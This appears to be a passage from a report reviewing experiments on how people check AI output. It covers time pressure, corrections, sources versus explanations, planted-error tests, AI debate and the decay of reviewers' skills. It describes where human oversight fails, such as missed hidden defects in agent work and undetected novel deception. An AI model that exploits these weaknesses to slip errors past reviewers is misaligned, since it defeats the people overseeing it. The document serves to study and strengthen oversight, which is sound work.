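The advice to protect reviewers from interruptions goes back to Gilbert's tone experiment, but later experiments have found conflicting effects of distraction. The evidence about time pressure is more direct. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people under time pressure were worse at adopting the AI's good advice and at resisting its bad advice, and their accuracy fell. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that time pressure raised pathology experts' reliance on AI advice from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The increase was small, but the participants were experts doing a familiar kind of task.

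Reviewers save effort even when nobody hurries them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An interface that approves with one click but requires a written justification for every rejection is therefore likely to produce too many approvals. Making both answers take the same effort would be fairer but slower.

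Slower review is harder to sustain when AI also increases the amount of material to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI. Better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. An agency that slows down to improve its accuracy will also need more reviewers, or a rule for turning applications away.

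### Saying what is true instead

People more easily remember that a statement is false when they know what is true instead, as when "not liberal" suggests "conservative". This suggests that a reviewer who rejects a claim should record the correct version, so that the next reader sees "The contract ends in June" rather than "The contract ends in March" marked with a red cross.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the closest test with a chatbot. In it, 120 people chatted with a friendly AI that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected the claim, always with a truth sandwich, which puts the falsehood between two statements of the truth. All three sources reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But nobody saw a bare "false" label, so the experiment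 doesn't show that the sandwich works better than a label.

People trusted the chatbot more when it corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than when someone else corrected it (4.8). Sen and Lee see this as an advantage, but for a reviewer it is also a risk, because a system that has just made a mistake may deserve a little less trust.

Finding the right answer takes much longer than spotting a wrong one, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. If the form requires reviewers to replace each claim they reject, they may approve doubtful claims to avoid the work, just as the people labelling data did. It would be safer to let them reject a claim at once and have someone else write the correction. An AI could draft the correction, but someone would then have to check the draft.

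### Evidence instead of explanations

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show the human raters who handled the difficult sentences. They compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. The most useful was a list of search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict, which raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters with this evidence did better than raters without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

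Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters had read several warnings that the material might mislead them.

A similar pattern appears in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where people answered hard questions with the help of an AI. When its answer was wrong, they were right this often:

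| What came with the AI's wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% |

Sources helped people check AI output but took extra time, and adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. Perhaps people who had read a fluent explanation saw less need to open the source links.

*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A proof that a reader can follow line by line might meet that condition, but a paragraph on why a drug is safe usually won't.

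A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. The physicians resisted the AI's wrong answers 92% of the time when they saw no citation they considered supportive, but only 35% of the time when they saw one. They judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a source generously because they already agreed with the answer. Still, the contrast with the Google DeepMind experiment suggests that it matters whether people see the evidence before the verdict or with it.

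Leaving people to find their own evidence also has problems. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research an AI's long answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because it is easy to find a page that seems to support an answer.

Another approach is to break the work into parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller questions, without seeing the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance. But not every task divides this well, and a mistake can be invisible in each part viewed alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an AI that operated a web browser for them.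 On one task, ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong, and only two people noticed that the AI had assumed the user did not live in Washington. Each step could look fine to someone who didn't know about the assumption.

### Feedback and planted errors

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to rely less on a bad adviser only if they found out the right answers. Reviewers often don't find out, since a false claim they approve may go unnoticed or cause trouble only months later. An organisation can give reviewers faster feedback by mixing items with known answers in with the real ones and telling reviewers how they did on those items.

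It is uncertain how long the benefit lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They found and fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but one of 11 when the agent had completed a single task correctly after the visible failure. These numbers are small, but if alertness fades that quickly, an occasional planted error won't sustain it.

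Planted errors are more useful for measuring how well review works. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. Many experts who noticed an error didn't act on it. Overall, the experts revised their own ratings 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% after a correct rating.

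At these detection rates, how often an objection is right depends heavily on how common errors are. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, the experts catch about nine and raise eight false alarms. If only two are wrong, they catch about one and raise ten false alarms, so an objection is right only about one time in twelve. Colleagues may then start to ignore objections. *Flow-by-Flow* also notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur. Reviewers may therefore get worse as the AI gets better.

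Planting errors would make them less rare. But in the experiment with advertising badges, people who had seen mostly false claims guessed "false" far more often. If planted errors have the same effect, reviewers will also reject more true claims. An organisation that plants errors should therefore count the true claims its reviewers reject as well as the false ones they miss.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer who catches every sign error may still miss a kind of deception that nobody has imagined. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* still proposes planted-error tests for AI companies, and says that no one has yet run or published one on the people who review what the automated monitors flag.

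### Two AI systems before a human judge

A reviewer who hears only one side may not think of the objections to it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technical developments as their topic. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All 192 guessed first and then questioned a chatbot. Half of them also read AI arguments for both answers before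 the conversation.

| Experiment | How often the single AI was right | Accuracy before and after one AI | Accuracy before and after both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 50% | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |

The starting figure for Recchia and colleagues is the average of their two groups. The difference between the groups was not significant, and neither group beat the 75% that people would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

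Debate looks better in the first two experiments partly because they compared it with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Trusting that adviser was no better than tossing a coin. In most real reviews, the AI is right much more often, and a person who defers to it does fairly well. Debate then has to help with the wrong answers without making people doubt the right ones. The arguments for both sides did improve accuracy when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but they also left people's confidence less well matched to their accuracy.

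The 16-point gain in the experiment by Carro and colleagues should also be read with some caution. The judges started below 50%, the score expected from chance, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Their final score of 58% is only a little better than chance.

Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, showing raters one full AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate didn't make raters less accurate when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but it didn't help them when the verdict was right either, and the plain list of evidence worked significantly better. Some raters may have decided the two arguments cancelled out and ignored both.

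Debate also takes time. Each task in Rahman and colleagues' experiment took about 11 minutes, which is reasonable for deciding whether to approve a medical device but not for checking thousands of sentences. Where the stakes justify it, several judges are probably better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. AI judges would be cheaper, but debate did not consistently help the weaker models that Carro and colleagues tested.

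### Better with help, but no better without it

Two studies suggest that daily help from AI doesn't by itself teach reviewers to be harder to fool. One of them, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their judgments by 21% on average while they were using it. After four weeks, their unaided performance on new items was 15.3% worse than at the start.

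The study compared people with their own earlier performance, so fatigue or fading interest could explain some of the decline. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, addressed this by including a group that received no help. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with false captions. Some got links to evidence, some got a written explanation, and some got a chatbot that asked them questions about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict.

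The chatbot helped people most in telling true captions from false ones, but the improvement was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without help, none of the three groups had kept an advantage. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group that got no help, most clearly in India and Singapore. The links group declined least. This is discouraging for designers, because the chatbot took people through the steps of checking a claim instead of just telling them the answer.

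Neither study involved professional reviewers, who get far more practice. In the Google DeepMind experiments, raters without help scored 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after other rounds in which most had used AI help. So AI help doesn't necessarily prevent people from learning, although the score may also have risen because less able raters dropped out. By then, the list of evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An interface that helps beginners can therefore make the same people less accurate once they have become good at the job.

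Employers can check for both problems by regularly giving reviewers some claims with known answers and no AI help, and comparing the results with their assisted work. They may be tempted to skip these tests because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* observes, better automated checking makes human checking skill less valuable from day to day. But reviewers still need that skill when the automated checker fails, and by then it may be too late to start practising.
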